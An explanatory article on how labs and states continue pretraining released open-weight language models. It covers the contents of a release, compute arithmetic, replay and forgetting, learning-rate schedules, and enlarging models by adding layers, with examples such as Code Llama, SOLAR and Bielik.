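# Continued Pretraining of Released Open Weights by Well-Resourced Labs and States

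## What does a lab get when it downloads a model's weights?

Continued pretraining of released weights means training another organisation's published language model further on a large body of new text. The organisations that do this at scale are mostly companies, state-backed projects for a national language, and militaries. The distinction between state and company is not always clear. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counts publicly funded institutes, and private firms that a government can steer, as government builders.

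Labs and states that continue pretraining a released model start from training that someone else has paid for. The value of that training depends on what the download contains, what the first developer kept back, and what it is compared with.

### Weights, tokens and the stages of training

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) likens them to dials that an algorithm adjusts during training until the model predicts text well. Small models have a few billion weights. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled in July 2026 with a plan to publish the weights, has 2.8 trillion. Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta released in July 2024, is old but a more convenient example because Meta published both its token count and its chip hours, which many developers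 do not.

A separate component, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, before the model processes it. The Llama 3 tokenizer has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and each token covers 3.94 characters on average in a sample of English, according to the Llama Team's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). If a tokenizer covers a language poorly, the same sentence breaks into more tokens and takes more compute to process, so Meta's team set aside 28,000 entries for languages other than English.

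Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous text collection, which produces a base model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then teaches the base model to follow instructions and solve particular kinds of task. Meta added most of its safety measures during post-training, although it had also filtered some unsafe material out of the pretraining text. It released both the base model and the post-trained model, so a lab that continues pretraining from the base model starts without most of these safety measures.

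Continued pretraining resumes the first stage of training. The model still learns to predict the next token, training normally changes all the weights, and the new text runs to billions or trillions of tokens. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) reserve the term for training on at least 100 billion new tokens. Fine-tuning uses far less data, often a few thousand to a few million curated example questions and answers. In the lightest methods, developers train only a small set of added weights and leave the originals unchanged. In the figures that Lu and colleagues collected, Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, used 10 trillion tokens for pretraining and 8 billion for supervised fine-tuning, less than a tenth of one per cent as many.

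However, post-training can also take substantial compute. MiniMax-M1's developers continued pretraining their earlier model on 7.5 trillion tokens, then ran reinforcement learning, in which the model gets rewards for good answers, on 512 chips for three weeks. Pretraining and post-training differ in the kind of training signal as well as the amount.

### What a release contains and what it leaves out

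An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that most of these releases lack the training datasets and the training pipeline, although people often call them open source. In an audit of 41 releases from 17 model families, *What Carries Forward?* (2026) classes 27 as open-weight and 14 as open source or reproducible. The auditors chose the releases, so these counts don't estimate the proportions in the field as a whole.

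The weights of the 8B model take up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number, which fits on a memory stick. The download also includes a description of the architecture (32 layers, an internal width of 4,096 and 32 attention heads), which the lab needs to arrange the weights correctly. The lab needs the tokenizer too, because the model has only ever processed text split up by that tokenizer. A lab can replace or extend it, but then has to train the entries for the new tokens itself.

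The fourth item is a licence. Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* model card grants a free licence to modify the model and build others from it. Anyone who distributes a derived model must put "Llama" at the start of its name, and a company that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must ask Meta for permission. The attached use policy forbids military applications. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a licence with a threshold on user numbers does not count as free and open source. Other developers impose fewer conditions, and some use the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. A developer can enforce its terms only against people it can find and sue. Tse and colleagues note that after a release, the developer cannot see what others do with the weights or take them back.

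The most important omission is the training data. Further training on different text causes a model to lose earlier abilities, which is called forgetting. The standard remedy is replay, which means mixing some of the old text in with the new. A lab that downloads the weights does not have the old text, but it can use a substitute. *Replay on Demand* (2026) used another public corpus for experiments on Alibaba's Qwen3.5, whose pretraining data are unavailable. This still cut forgetting substantially, though the mismatch made it harder to track how much the model was retaining. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that text generated by the model itself was an adequate replacement for the real pretraining data. With either method, the lab still does not know what the model has already been trained on. It may spend money training on documents that were in the original corpus, and it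 cannot rule out that its test questions were there too.

Releases also tend to lack the optimizer state. Adam, the usual training algorithm, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares, and a lab without them has to build them up again. This seems to matter little. Ibrahim and colleagues discarded the state in a test with a 405-million-parameter model, which is small by current standards, and the result was no worse.

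Intermediate checkpoints, the saved copies of the weights from earlier in training, matter more. Developers usually lower the learning rate, the size of each adjustment, towards the end of pretraining. This improves the finished model but makes it a poorer starting point for further training. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained 8-billion-parameter models in two stages of pretraining. Models whose learning rate had dropped to a tenth of its peak in the first stage finished the second with average benchmark scores some five to ten points lower than a model that had kept a constant rate until then. A downloader can raise the rate again. Ibrahim and colleagues found that this restores the model's capacity to learn from new text but increases forgetting. The original developer can more easily return to a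 checkpoint from before the rate fell, as DeepSeek did when it trained its V2 model on another 6 trillion tokens. An outsider could have done the same only if DeepSeek had published such a checkpoint.

Some developers publish everything. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies a release that includes checkpoints from each major stage, the data mixtures and the training code. A lab that chose such a base used to get a somewhat weaker model. In *Olmo 3*'s comparisons (2025), the best fully open 32-billion-parameter base model was still a few points behind strong open-weight ones. Instella-MoE, which is small, matches or beats open-weight models with a similar number of active parameters.

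Developers disagree about whether the gaps disqualify a base. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), an effort to build fully open search agents, rules out models built on a base with undisclosed data, because researchers need to be able to change the data and try other recipes. *Thomson* (2026) makes the opposing case that a lab can train each new generation from its own previous checkpoint, so that after a few rounds the foreign origin hardly matters. That is a fair answer to the worry that releases may stop, but it doesn't help a lab that wants to know what was in the first 15 trillion tokens of training data.

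### Counting the compute

The usual yardstick for training is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived a rule of thumb for it. To predict one token, a model performs about one multiplication and one addition for each of its N parameters, so 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as many again, 4N. A training run on D tokens therefore costs

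C ≈ 6ND.

The rule is accurate enough for the purpose. For Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, it gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, matching the figure in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. The European Commission gives developers the same formula for estimating their training compute and accepts an error of up to 30 per cent.

The table below shows the calculations for the 8B model. The last column is scaled down from the 1.46 million Nvidia H100 hours that Meta reports for the original training.

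| Training | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Share of original | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pretraining | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 100% | 1,460,000 |
| Continued pretraining, modest | 100 billion | 4.8 × 10²¹ | 0.7% | about 9,700 |
| Continued pretraining, large | 1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²² | 7% | about 97,000 |

Since N is the same in every row, the share is the ratio of the token counts. Chip hours from a real project give a similar share. The Singaporean team trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama on 200 billion further tokens, 1.3 per cent of the original count. This took about 76,000 chip hours, based on the figures in Lu and colleagues. Meta had used 7 million for its own 70-billion-parameter model, so the share in hours was 1.1 per cent.

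In a mixture of experts, a model with many parallel sub-networks of which only a few process each token, N is the number of parameters active per token. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token, so putting the larger number into the formula would overstate its training compute eighteenfold. The formula also omits the compute needed to relate each token to all the others in view. Kaplan and colleagues show that this is small as long as the text window is much shorter than twelve times the model's internal width, or about 49,000 tokens for Llama 3.1 8B. Pretraining that model with an 8,000-token window is well within this limit, but further training on documents of 128,000 tokens takes considerably more compute than 6ND.

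### Three measures of a head start

A lab that spends compute C on further training of released weights reaches quality R(C). If it started from random weights, it would reach quality S(C) with the same compute.

The first measure is compute saved at equal quality. If training from scratch would need a budget C′ to match the quality that further training reaches with budget C, so that S(C′) = R(C), the lab saves C′ − C. Ibrahim and colleagues took this approach, comparing their further-trained models with models trained from scratch on the old and new data together. The further-trained models matched the others on average with a fraction of the compute, but the researchers had the original data for replay, which most downloaders lack. The second measure is calendar time, the number of months by which the lab finishes earlier. The third is quality gained at equal budget, R(C) − S(C).

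As long as more compute never makes a model worse, the first and third measures agree on whether there is a head start. Both turn negative past the crossover, the compute budget beyond which training from scratch gives the better model. But they can differ widely on the size of the head start, because returns to compute diminish. Kaplan and colleagues found that the prediction error of a well-proportioned model is proportional to compute to the power of −0.05. If released weights let a lab use 10²² FLOP to match a model that would take 10²³ FLOP to train from scratch, the lab saves 90 per cent of the compute. Yet a rival that used the same 10²² FLOP to train from scratch would end with an error only about 12 per cent higher, and how much that matters depends on the task. Later researchers revised the exponents but still found diminishing returns.

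Calendar time depends on how many chips the lab owns. On 64 H100s, the original training of the 8B model would take more than two and a half years at Meta's speed per chip, while training on 100 billion further tokens would take six days. On 16,000 H100s, the number Meta used for its largest model, the original run would take about four days, so a lab of that size saves the same number of FLOP but very little machine time. It may still save months of other work. A developer who starts from scratch has to collect and clean trillions of tokens and find experienced people, and Lu and colleagues warn that losing one lead architect can set a frontier project back by months or even years.

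The 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP that Meta used to train Llama 3 8B is a poor guide to what the weights are worth to another lab. Only 8 per cent of the Llama 3 training mix was multilingual text, so a lab that wants a model for Thai inherits a great deal of training on English, mathematics and code, only some of which helps with Thai. Meta also trained the 8B model on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter because it wanted a small model that takes little compute to run. About 20 would have been the most efficient use of training compute, so much of it went on small, late improvements.

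The downloader does not pay that bill. Meta had already paid it before the release, and another copy of the file costs almost nothing. Meta also notes that others will not have to repeat the energy use of training. The saving is larger than the formula's estimate because, as Lu and colleagues caution, published training costs often cover only the final run and leave out earlier failed attempts and experiments with data and design. But every rival can download the same file, so released weights put a lab ahead only of those that start from scratch.

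## How does continued pretraining work, and what does the model gain and forget?

Before a lab trains a downloaded base model further, it chooses how much old text to mix with the new, how far to raise the learning rate, and whether to change the tokenizer. Many labs save their best data for the end of the run and add a phase on long documents. The data mixture and the learning rate have the most influence on how much the model forgets.

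### Choosing a base

The model with the highest benchmark scores is not always the best starting point, because lowering the learning rate during pretraining makes a model harder to train further. Wang, Tissue and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models*, use the term "loss potential" for the ratio of a model's final learning rate to its peak rate. They continued pretraining several small models, and those with a higher loss potential predicted the new text better, even when they raised the learning rate again for all of the models. They recommend that developers publish a version with high loss potential.

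How much a model forgets also depends on how much data it was originally trained on relative to its size. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, a tiny model with 6 million parameters, trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter, could not learn Spanish without getting worse at English. A model trained on only 20 tokens per parameter improved at Spanish and kept its English. This is probably because a model can store only a few bits of information per parameter, and the first model was nearly full. Llama 3.1 8B, at about 1,900 tokens per parameter, lies between the two.

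### Mixing old text with new

Researchers usually measure forgetting by the model's loss on text like its original training data. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct next token, averaged over the text, so lower is better.

Ibrahim and colleagues measured how replay changes this loss. They pretrained a 405-million-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a mostly English collection, and then trained it on 200 billion tokens of mainly German web text. Replayed tokens replaced German ones, so every continued pretraining run used the same compute.

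| Training | Loss on the Pile | Loss on German |
|---|---|---|
| Pile only | 2.17 | – |
| Then German, no replay | 3.56 | 1.11 |
| Then German, 1% replay | 2.83 | 1.12 |
| Then German, 5% replay | 2.57 | 1.12 |
| Then German, 25% replay | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| Then German, 50% replay | 2.24 | 1.22 |
| From scratch on both, 500 billion tokens | 2.26 | 1.25 |

Without replay, the typical probability the model gave the correct token in the Pile fell from 11 per cent to 3 per cent, and its average score on English benchmarks fell from 34.0 to 29.2. Replaying 1 per cent prevented about half of the increase in loss while hardly harming the model's German. With 25 per cent replay, the English benchmark score recovered to 32.5, and the model's average loss across the two collections equalled that of the model trained from scratch on both. Training from scratch had taken two and a half times as much compute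 as the further run.

Replay works because it puts some old text in each batch. If a change to the weights makes the model worse at the old text, the training loss rises, and later steps counteract the change.

The model forgets less when the new text resembles the old. Ibrahim and colleagues also moved a 10-billion-parameter model from the Pile to 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a newer English collection. Its loss on the Pile rose from 1.75 to 1.98 without replay, but only to 1.79 with 5 per cent replay. With replay, its average benchmark score rose from 43.5 to 47.7. A model trained from scratch on both collections, with twice the compute of the further run, averaged 48.0. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing scores 25, the model trained from scratch scored 37.8 and the further-trained one 28.8, a gap that a lab looking only at averages could miss.

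Averages can hide other losses too. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reviews work in which the model forgot many individual examples while overall accuracy stayed stable, and other work that found drift in instruction following and calibration. Forgetting can also weaken safety behaviour, which matters for a lab that starts from a safety-trained model.

More replay does not always help. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens of general web text, then trained copies of it on 50 billion tokens of mathematics and replay in different proportions. They gave each copy the same fine-tuning and tested it on school mathematics problems. The copy trained on mathematics alone solved 19.3 per cent, while those with 1.6 billion, 8 billion and 16 billion tokens of replay solved 16.2, 21.0 and 15.2 per cent respectively. Qi and colleagues recommend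 a replay budget of around 5 per cent, but the best-scoring copy had 16 per cent. Oddly, the scores also fall, rise and fall again as replay increases, so some of the differences may be noise. The results suggest that a lab can replay a moderate amount of old text without losing much of the new subject. Kotha and Liang, cited in *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, had a more favourable result. They found that replaying general text made training up to 2.06 times as data-efficient on the target task.

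An outsider has to replay a substitute for the original training data, which can make forgetting worse. *Forgetting in Language Models* trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and replayed public data from Olmo 3 because Meta's were unavailable. With ordinary next-token training on the substitute text, the model forgot more than it did with no replay at all. The paper suggests this happened because the model had to learn two new kinds of text, Verilog and the substitute data.

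The researchers avoided the problem by changing the training objective. They kept a frozen copy of the original model and penalised the new one when its next-token probabilities on the replay text moved away from the copy's. This almost eliminated forgetting, both when the replay text came from Olmo 3's data and when the model generated it from only the marker that opens a document. However, the method requires running the frozen copy alongside the new model, and the researchers tested it only on models with up to about 1 billion parameters.

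A fully open base model makes replay easier. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes post-training that starts from Nemotron 3 Super, whose post-training data are public. Jupiter-N's developers replayed some of those data alongside text the model had generated. But even with perfect replay, an outsider would be at a disadvantage, because only the original developer can choose what goes into early pretraining. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* reports that models that had seen the specialist text at that stage kept an advantage at every level of replay.

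### Raising the learning rate again

The learning rate drops at the end of pretraining, so labs often raise it again (called re-warming) when they continue training, then lower it over the rest of the run. Ibrahim and colleagues raised it tenfold, back to its original peak, during the first 1 per cent of steps. The model learned the new text better this way than at a constant high or low rate.

Re-warming, which means raising the learning rate again, causes some forgetting by itself. *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2023) re-warmed a model and kept training it on the Pile, its original training data. The model's loss on the Pile rose by as much as 0.1 and was slow to recover. When the training data changed to SlimPajama, loss on the Pile rose by as much as 0.35. So a substantial part of the early damage seems to come from the larger steps rather than the new text. One possible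 explanation in the paper is that pretraining leaves the weights near a minimum of the loss, larger steps move them out of it, and they return only as the learning rate falls. If the text has changed in the meantime, they would be less likely to return to the same place.

Wang and colleagues separate these effects in a formula for the loss after t steps of further training:

L(t) = L_base(t) + B · (1 − (1 + E · S)^(−β))

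L_base is the loss the model would have reached if it had continued on its old data with the same learning rates, so it includes the effect of raising and lowering the rate. The second part is the effect of changing the text. S is the sum of the learning rates over all the further steps, and B, E and β are constants fitted to training runs. On old text, the second part starts at zero and grows towards B. A higher learning rate makes S grow faster, so the model moves away from its old data sooner. Replay shrinks the second part by making the new mixture more like the old one.

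The formula fitted models with 106 million to 1.7 billion parameters. It also fitted Llama 3.2 1B when the researchers used a public dataset in place of Meta's undisclosed data. The formula implies that if the base model is already well trained or the new text is very different from the old data, the loss on the old data never returns to its starting value, however long the lab trains.

Re-warming the learning rate does not help in every study. In *Reuse, Don't Retrain*, Parmar, Satheesh and colleagues (2024) took a 15-billion-parameter NVIDIA model that had seen 8 trillion tokens and trained it on 300 billion more. They got their best average score, 55.7, by starting from the final pretraining learning rate and lowering it further. Three schedules with a warm-up scored between 54.8 and 55.1. Re-warming probably did mostly harm here because nearly all the further text came from the original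 sources, which left the model little to adapt to. Meta's team, by contrast, trained a general model on mostly code to make Code Llama, and got the best results with the base model's original learning rate.

Labs have usually found a good learning rate by trial and error. Zhou, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training*, try to predict it. They first train models with 100 and 500 million parameters on the new data, at various learning rates and batch sizes (the amount of text per weight update), to work out how the best settings change with compute. Then they measure the base model's loss on the new data and estimate how much compute a model trained from scratch on that data would need to reach the same loss. They add this "equivalent compute" to the compute planned for continued pretraining and use the settings predicted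 for the total.

They tested the method on 55 billion further tokens. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the predicted settings gave an average score of 51.3, while a learning rate ten times higher gave 47.6 and cut the score on a coding test from 29.8 to 18.3. For a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters, a rate five times too high reduced the average from 57.9 to 50.8. These scores compare finished models, so they don't separate forgetting from poorer learning. The search took 92 per cent less compute than trying nine settings on the 8-billion-parameter model.

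The equivalent compute is hard to believe as a measure of the head start. For the 8-billion-parameter model it came to 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 0.25% of what the 6ND rule gives for its original training on 6 trillion tokens. Most of the new data was ordinary English web text, on which a well-trained model should have a much larger head start. The estimate also extrapolates from far smaller models. It seems useful for choosing a learning rate, but not for estimating how much downloaded weights are worth.

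A lab can also limit forgetting by keeping the learning rate very low. In *The Data Efficiency Frontier of Financial Foundation Models*, Ponnock (2025) trained two small Llama models on 400 million tokens of company filings at a low, fixed rate. Their loss on Wikipedia text changed by only about 0.01, even without replay. This was a tiny run by the standards of continued pretraining, and it used a narrow kind of text. At larger scales, a low rate takes a lot of compute. *Forgetting in Language Models* found that the number of steps needed to reach a given loss is inversely proportional to the rate, so halving the rate doubles the compute. With replay, the researchers could use a high rate without much forgetting.

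### Saving the best data for last

Parmar and colleagues had a small set of question-and-answer examples, totalling 2.8 billion tokens, that covered reasoning, science and general knowledge. Mixing it in from the start of the 300-billion-token run gave an average score of 53.4, while saving it for the last 50 billion tokens gave 54.3. They later found that it was best to switch data when the learning rate had fallen to a fifth of its starting value. By then the training steps are small enough that the switch doesn't disrupt training, but large enough for the model to learn from the new data.

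Their experiments also separate the gain from extra compute from the gain from better data, which few other studies do.

| Version of the NVIDIA model | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| After the original 8 trillion tokens | 48.9 | – |
| 300 billion more tokens of the original mixture | 51.5 | 2.6 |
| Same number of tokens, better mixture | 55.4 | 3.9 |
| Better learning rate schedule and switching point | 56.1 | 0.7 |

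Better data accounts for more than half of the improvement. More training on the old mixture accounts for a little over a third, including the benefit of lowering the learning rate to zero. Returns soon diminished as tokens were added. The full recipe scored 55.0 after 100 billion tokens (1.25 per cent of the original training) and only 56.8 after a trillion. Parmar and colleagues think this is because the longer run repeated the same documents. When they filled the final phase of the trillion-token run with documents similar to the question-and-answer examples, the score rose to 57.9 with no extra compute.

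The average covers only four tests, and about three quarters of the gain at 300 billion tokens comes from one of them, a set of school mathematics problems in Spanish, Japanese and Thai. The score on that test rose from 24.9 to 46.1. The MMLU score rose from 59.3 to 63.8, and the scores on the other two tests, of common sense and coding, rose by less than two points each. Some of the improvement in mathematics may come from practice with test-style questions. None of the four scores ended below its starting value, so the model showed no measurable forgetting on these tests.

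### New tokens and longer documents

Most labs keep the base model's tokenizer or add only a few entries. For Code Llama, Meta added four tokens that mark the parts of a document with a gap in it, so that the model could be trained to fill in missing code as well as continue it. Programmers need this when editing the middle of a file. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder has similar tokens, plus others that mark repository names and the boundaries between files. Larger changes matter mostly to labs that add a language.

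Training on long documents takes more compute per token, so developers usually do it in a separate phase. Models like these record each token's position by rotating parts of its internal representation at different speeds. If the rotation is too fast, distant positions become hard to tell apart. For *Code Llama*, Rozière, Gehring and colleagues (2023) slowed the rotation by raising one constant from 10,000 to 1,000,000, and trained on sequences of 16,384 tokens, up from 4,096 for the base model. This phase used about 20 billion tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model. The models then worked stably on inputs of up to 100,000 tokens, with a moderate effect on standard coding scores.

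Alibaba's team used far more data in this phase. *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (Hui, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes training on about 300 billion tokens of long code documents to extend the training window from 8,192 to 32,768 tokens. Another technique extended the usable length to about 131,000 tokens.

### The largest runs

Code Llama was an early example of continued pretraining at this scale. Meta trained three sizes of its Llama 2 model on 500 billion further tokens and the largest size on a trillion. The mixture was 85 per cent code, 8 per cent text about code and 7 per cent ordinary text. On HumanEval, a test of short Python programming problems, the 7-billion-parameter model improved from 12.2 to 33.5 per cent and the 70-billion-parameter model from 30.5 to 53.0 per cent. The smallest Code Llama did better on this test than the largest Llama 2, which had ten times as many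 parameters. Rozière and colleagues also found that starting from Llama 2 gave better results than training the same architecture on code alone with the same budget. Because the Code Llama models received a great deal of both extra compute and extra data, comparing them with Llama 2 does not show how much each contributed.

Continued pretraining can be a major training run in its own right. Qwen2.5-Coder, which comes in six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, was trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens beyond those used for the general Qwen2.5 models. The general models were pretrained on 18 trillion tokens, according to *A Comparative Study of Specialized LLMs as Dense Retrievers* (2025). By the 6ND rule, the further training of the largest Coder model took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than Meta used to pretrain Llama 3.1 8B from scratch.

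Hui and colleagues tested three mixtures on the 7-billion-parameter model, and the results show how much general ability a specialist run can cost.

| Test | Code only | 70% code, 20% text, 10% mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Common coding tests | 49.8 | 48.3 |
| BigCodeBench (coding) | 40.3 | 38.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 42.8 | 62.9 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 58.3 | 73.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 23.8 | 64.5 |

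The team chose the mixed data. The model trained on it scored one or two points lower on coding, but 20 points higher on MMLU and 41 points higher on school mathematics. These scores compare two further-trained models, so they do not show how far either fell below the original. The differences also combine two effects, because the mathematics data taught the model new material while the ordinary text mainly helped it retain what it already knew.

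Newer runs have been similarly long or longer. DeepSeek reportedly trained V3.1-Base on about 840 billion further tokens, and Moonshot reportedly trained Kimi K2.5 on about 15 trillion. Token counts alone do not show what either model gained or forgot.

In all of these cases except Composer 2, from the coding-tool company Cursor, the lab that trained the model further had also developed the base. Alibaba took the ordinary text for Qwen2.5-Coder from the Qwen2.5 pretraining corpus, which was already cleaned, and removed the code so that it would not overlap with the new data. DeepSeek took 30 per cent of the data for its further training of V2 from the model's original training data. Someone who had only downloaded the weights would not have had this text. They would also have lacked the optimizer state, but Parmar and colleagues found that this hardly matters, even at 15 billion parameters.

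An outsider with the same budget should therefore expect somewhat more forgetting than these developers had, or a slower run. How much more is uncertain, because researchers have tested the best substitutes for the original data on small models, and nobody has published a comparison of an insider and an outsider training the same large base model on the same new text.

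## How can a released model be made deeper or wider?

Continued pretraining normally keeps the base model's shape, which limits a lab to the sizes the original developer released. To get a bigger model, the lab can build a larger network from the downloaded weights and train it further. It can make the model deeper by adding layers, or wider by adding neurons to each layer. Either change increases the compute needed per token, in both training and use. A lab can also enlarge a model by copying parts of it to make a mixture of experts.

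### Copying layers

Most current language models are transformers, in which each token has a hidden state, a list of numbers that passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds a correction to the numbers but keeps the list the same length. The layers therefore fit together in any order, although the model may predict badly if they are rearranged.

The South Korean company Upstage used this property to build a 10.7-billion-parameter model from Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *SOLAR 10.7B*, call the method depth up-scaling. They made a second copy of the model, removed the last 8 layers from the first copy and the first 8 from the second, and joined what was left. For a model with n layers and m removed from each copy, the new number of layers is

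s = 2(n − m) = 2 × (32 − 8) = 48.

The hidden state now passes through layers 1 to 24 and then layers 9 to 32, so the middle 16 layers appear twice. Each layer of Mistral 7B holds about 218 million weights, so the 16 extra layers raise the total from 7.2 to 10.7 billion.

The enlarged model starts out worse than the original because layer 24 now feeds a copy of layer 9, which in Mistral's own training had only received the output of layer 8. Joining two complete copies would have created a bigger mismatch, with layer 32 feeding layer 1. Removing 8 layers from each copy cuts the jump from 31 layers to 15. Kim and colleagues found that performance recovered quickly with further training, and they think this is because the mismatch was confined to one place. They chose 8 mainly to suit their hardware and did not establish whether another number would work better.

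After further training, SOLAR averaged 66.0 on six English tests, compared with 61.0 for Mistral 7B. More than half of the gain came from GSM8K, a school mathematics test, where the score rose from 37.8 to 55.5. The MMLU score rose by only about one point. It is unclear how much the added layers contributed, because the model was also trained on new text, and Kim and colleagues' experiments varied the fine-tuning but not the enlargement. NVIDIA's 15-billion-parameter model, described earlier, gained seven points on a different set of tests without being enlarged.

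Others have used the same recipe with different layer counts. *XMainframe* (2024), a model for old business software, expanded DeepSeek-Coder 7B from 30 layers to 48 by joining two copies after removing 6 layers from each.

### Inserting layers that change nothing at first

A lab can avoid the initial drop by adding layers that have no effect until training changes them. Researchers at Tencent and the University of Hong Kong did this in *LLaMA Pro* (2024). They divided the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B into eight groups of four and inserted a copy of each group's last layer directly after it, giving 40 layers and 8.3 billion parameters.

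Each layer has two parts, one that relates tokens to each other and one that processes each token separately. Both multiply their result by an output matrix before adding it to the hidden state. The researchers set these matrices to zero in the new layers, so the layers added nothing at first and the enlarged model made exactly the same predictions as Llama 2. Training can still change the zeros because the inputs to these matrices are not zero. An earlier proposal put the zeros in the normalisation step instead, but in Llama's architecture those weights would have received no gradient and stayed at zero.

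The researchers then froze the original layers and trained only the new ones, on 80 billion tokens of code and mathematics. This took 16 Nvidia H800 chips about a week. The table gives averages of the published scores on five general tests and two coding tests.

| Model | Further tokens | General tests | Coding tests | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | – | 58.3 | 16.6 | 14.5 |
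| LLaMA Pro | 80 billion | 58.6 | 30.9 | 17.9 |
| Code Llama 7B | 500 billion | 46.7 | 37.5 | 5.2 |

LLaMA Pro gained about two thirds as much in coding as Code Llama and lost almost nothing elsewhere. This is attractive to an outsider because the researchers used no replay and so did not need Llama 2's original data. However, the comparison does not show how much of the benefit came from freezing, because Code Llama was trained on six times as many further tokens, which probably increased both its coding ability and its forgetting.

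Freezing the old weights saves at most a third of the compute per token. Training takes roughly 6N operations per token, and freezing largely removes only the 2N that compute updates to the old weights. The model still has to predict each token and pass the error back through the frozen layers. LLaMA Pro took far less compute than Code Llama mainly because its training run was much shorter.

### Bielik

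Poland's Bielik models, developed by the open-science project SpeakLeash and the academic computing centre Cyfronet, are an example of depth up-scaling in sustained use. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (Ociepa, Flis and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team enlarged Mistral 7B v0.2 from 32 layers to 50 for the second version. Getting 50 layers from two copies of the model means removing 7 from each, although the report's text gives the number as 8. The team stopped at 50 layers, or 11.2 billion parameters, so that the model would still run on a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. They then trained it on two passes through 198 billion tokens, including 90 billion of Polish and a large amount of English to limit forgetting.

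For *Bielik 11B v3*, Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2026) started again from the same Mistral weights and enlarged them in the same way. This time they trained on 1.1 trillion tokens in 32 languages, with Polish making up 54 per cent of the documents. By the 6ND rule, this took about 7.4 × 10²² FLOP, a tenth of what Meta used to pretrain Llama 3.1 8B.

The team also made a smaller model by using depth up-scaling to take Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B from 36 layers to 56 (Ociepa, Flis and colleagues, 2025, *Bielik v3 Small*). The scores below come from a Polish leaderboard that covers tasks such as answering questions and classifying text.

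| Model | Layers | Further training data | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 32 | – | 38.8 | 46.0 |
| Bielik 4.5B v3 | 60 | 292 billion tokens | 45.5 | 56.1 |
| Bielik 11B v2 | 50 | 198 billion tokens, used twice | 58.1 | 65.7 |
| Bielik 11B v3 | 50 | 1.1 trillion tokens | 55.2 | 65.9 |

Bielik version 2 scored 19 points higher than the Mistral model it came from. SOLAR, which Upstage enlarged in nearly the same way but did not design for Polish, scored 47.5 on the same test, so the Polish data probably account for much of Bielik's gain.

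Version 3 did worse than version 2 as a base model despite far more training, possibly because the team spread the training over so many languages. After post-training, version 3 was slightly ahead, and it did clearly better than the last release of version 2 on a test of Polish language and culture (71.8 against 65.5) and on Polish medical exams (50.2 against 44.9). The team had also expanded its post-training, so the longer pretraining may not explain all of the improvement.

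The team both enlarged the small model and replaced its tokenizer. Qwen's tokenizer splits the preamble of the Polish constitution into 625 tokens, while the team's own Polish tokenizer produces only 375. Embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent each token at the model's input, so a new tokenizer makes most of the old ones useless. The team built new embeddings from those of similar old tokens and duplicated the outermost layers, bringing the total to 60 layers. Before unfreezing the rest of the network, they trained only the embeddings and the duplicated layers on 56 billion tokens, so that these could adapt to the new vocabulary without changing the middle layers.

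The team at first kept Mistral's tokenizer for the 11-billion-parameter version 3 because the model had to handle many languages. *Advancing Polish Language Modeling through Tokenizer Optimization* (2026) reports on a later variant with a Polish tokenizer. The variant scored 3.80 on a test of difficult Polish texts, compared with 3.73 for the original, so changing the tokenizer did not hurt performance on that test.

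### Widening layers

Widening is harder to do by copying, because every neuron connects to many others. Net2Net, a method from 2016, splits a neuron into identical copies and divides the weights on their outgoing connections by the number of copies. If a neuron with output h has an outgoing weight w, it contributes wh to the next layer. Two copies with weight w/2 contribute

(w/2)h + (w/2)h = wh,

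so the wider model starts with the same predictions as the original. Researchers call this function-preserving growth. Its weakness is that identical copies also receive identical updates, and the model gains nothing from having two of them. The usual remedy is to add a little random noise to the copies.

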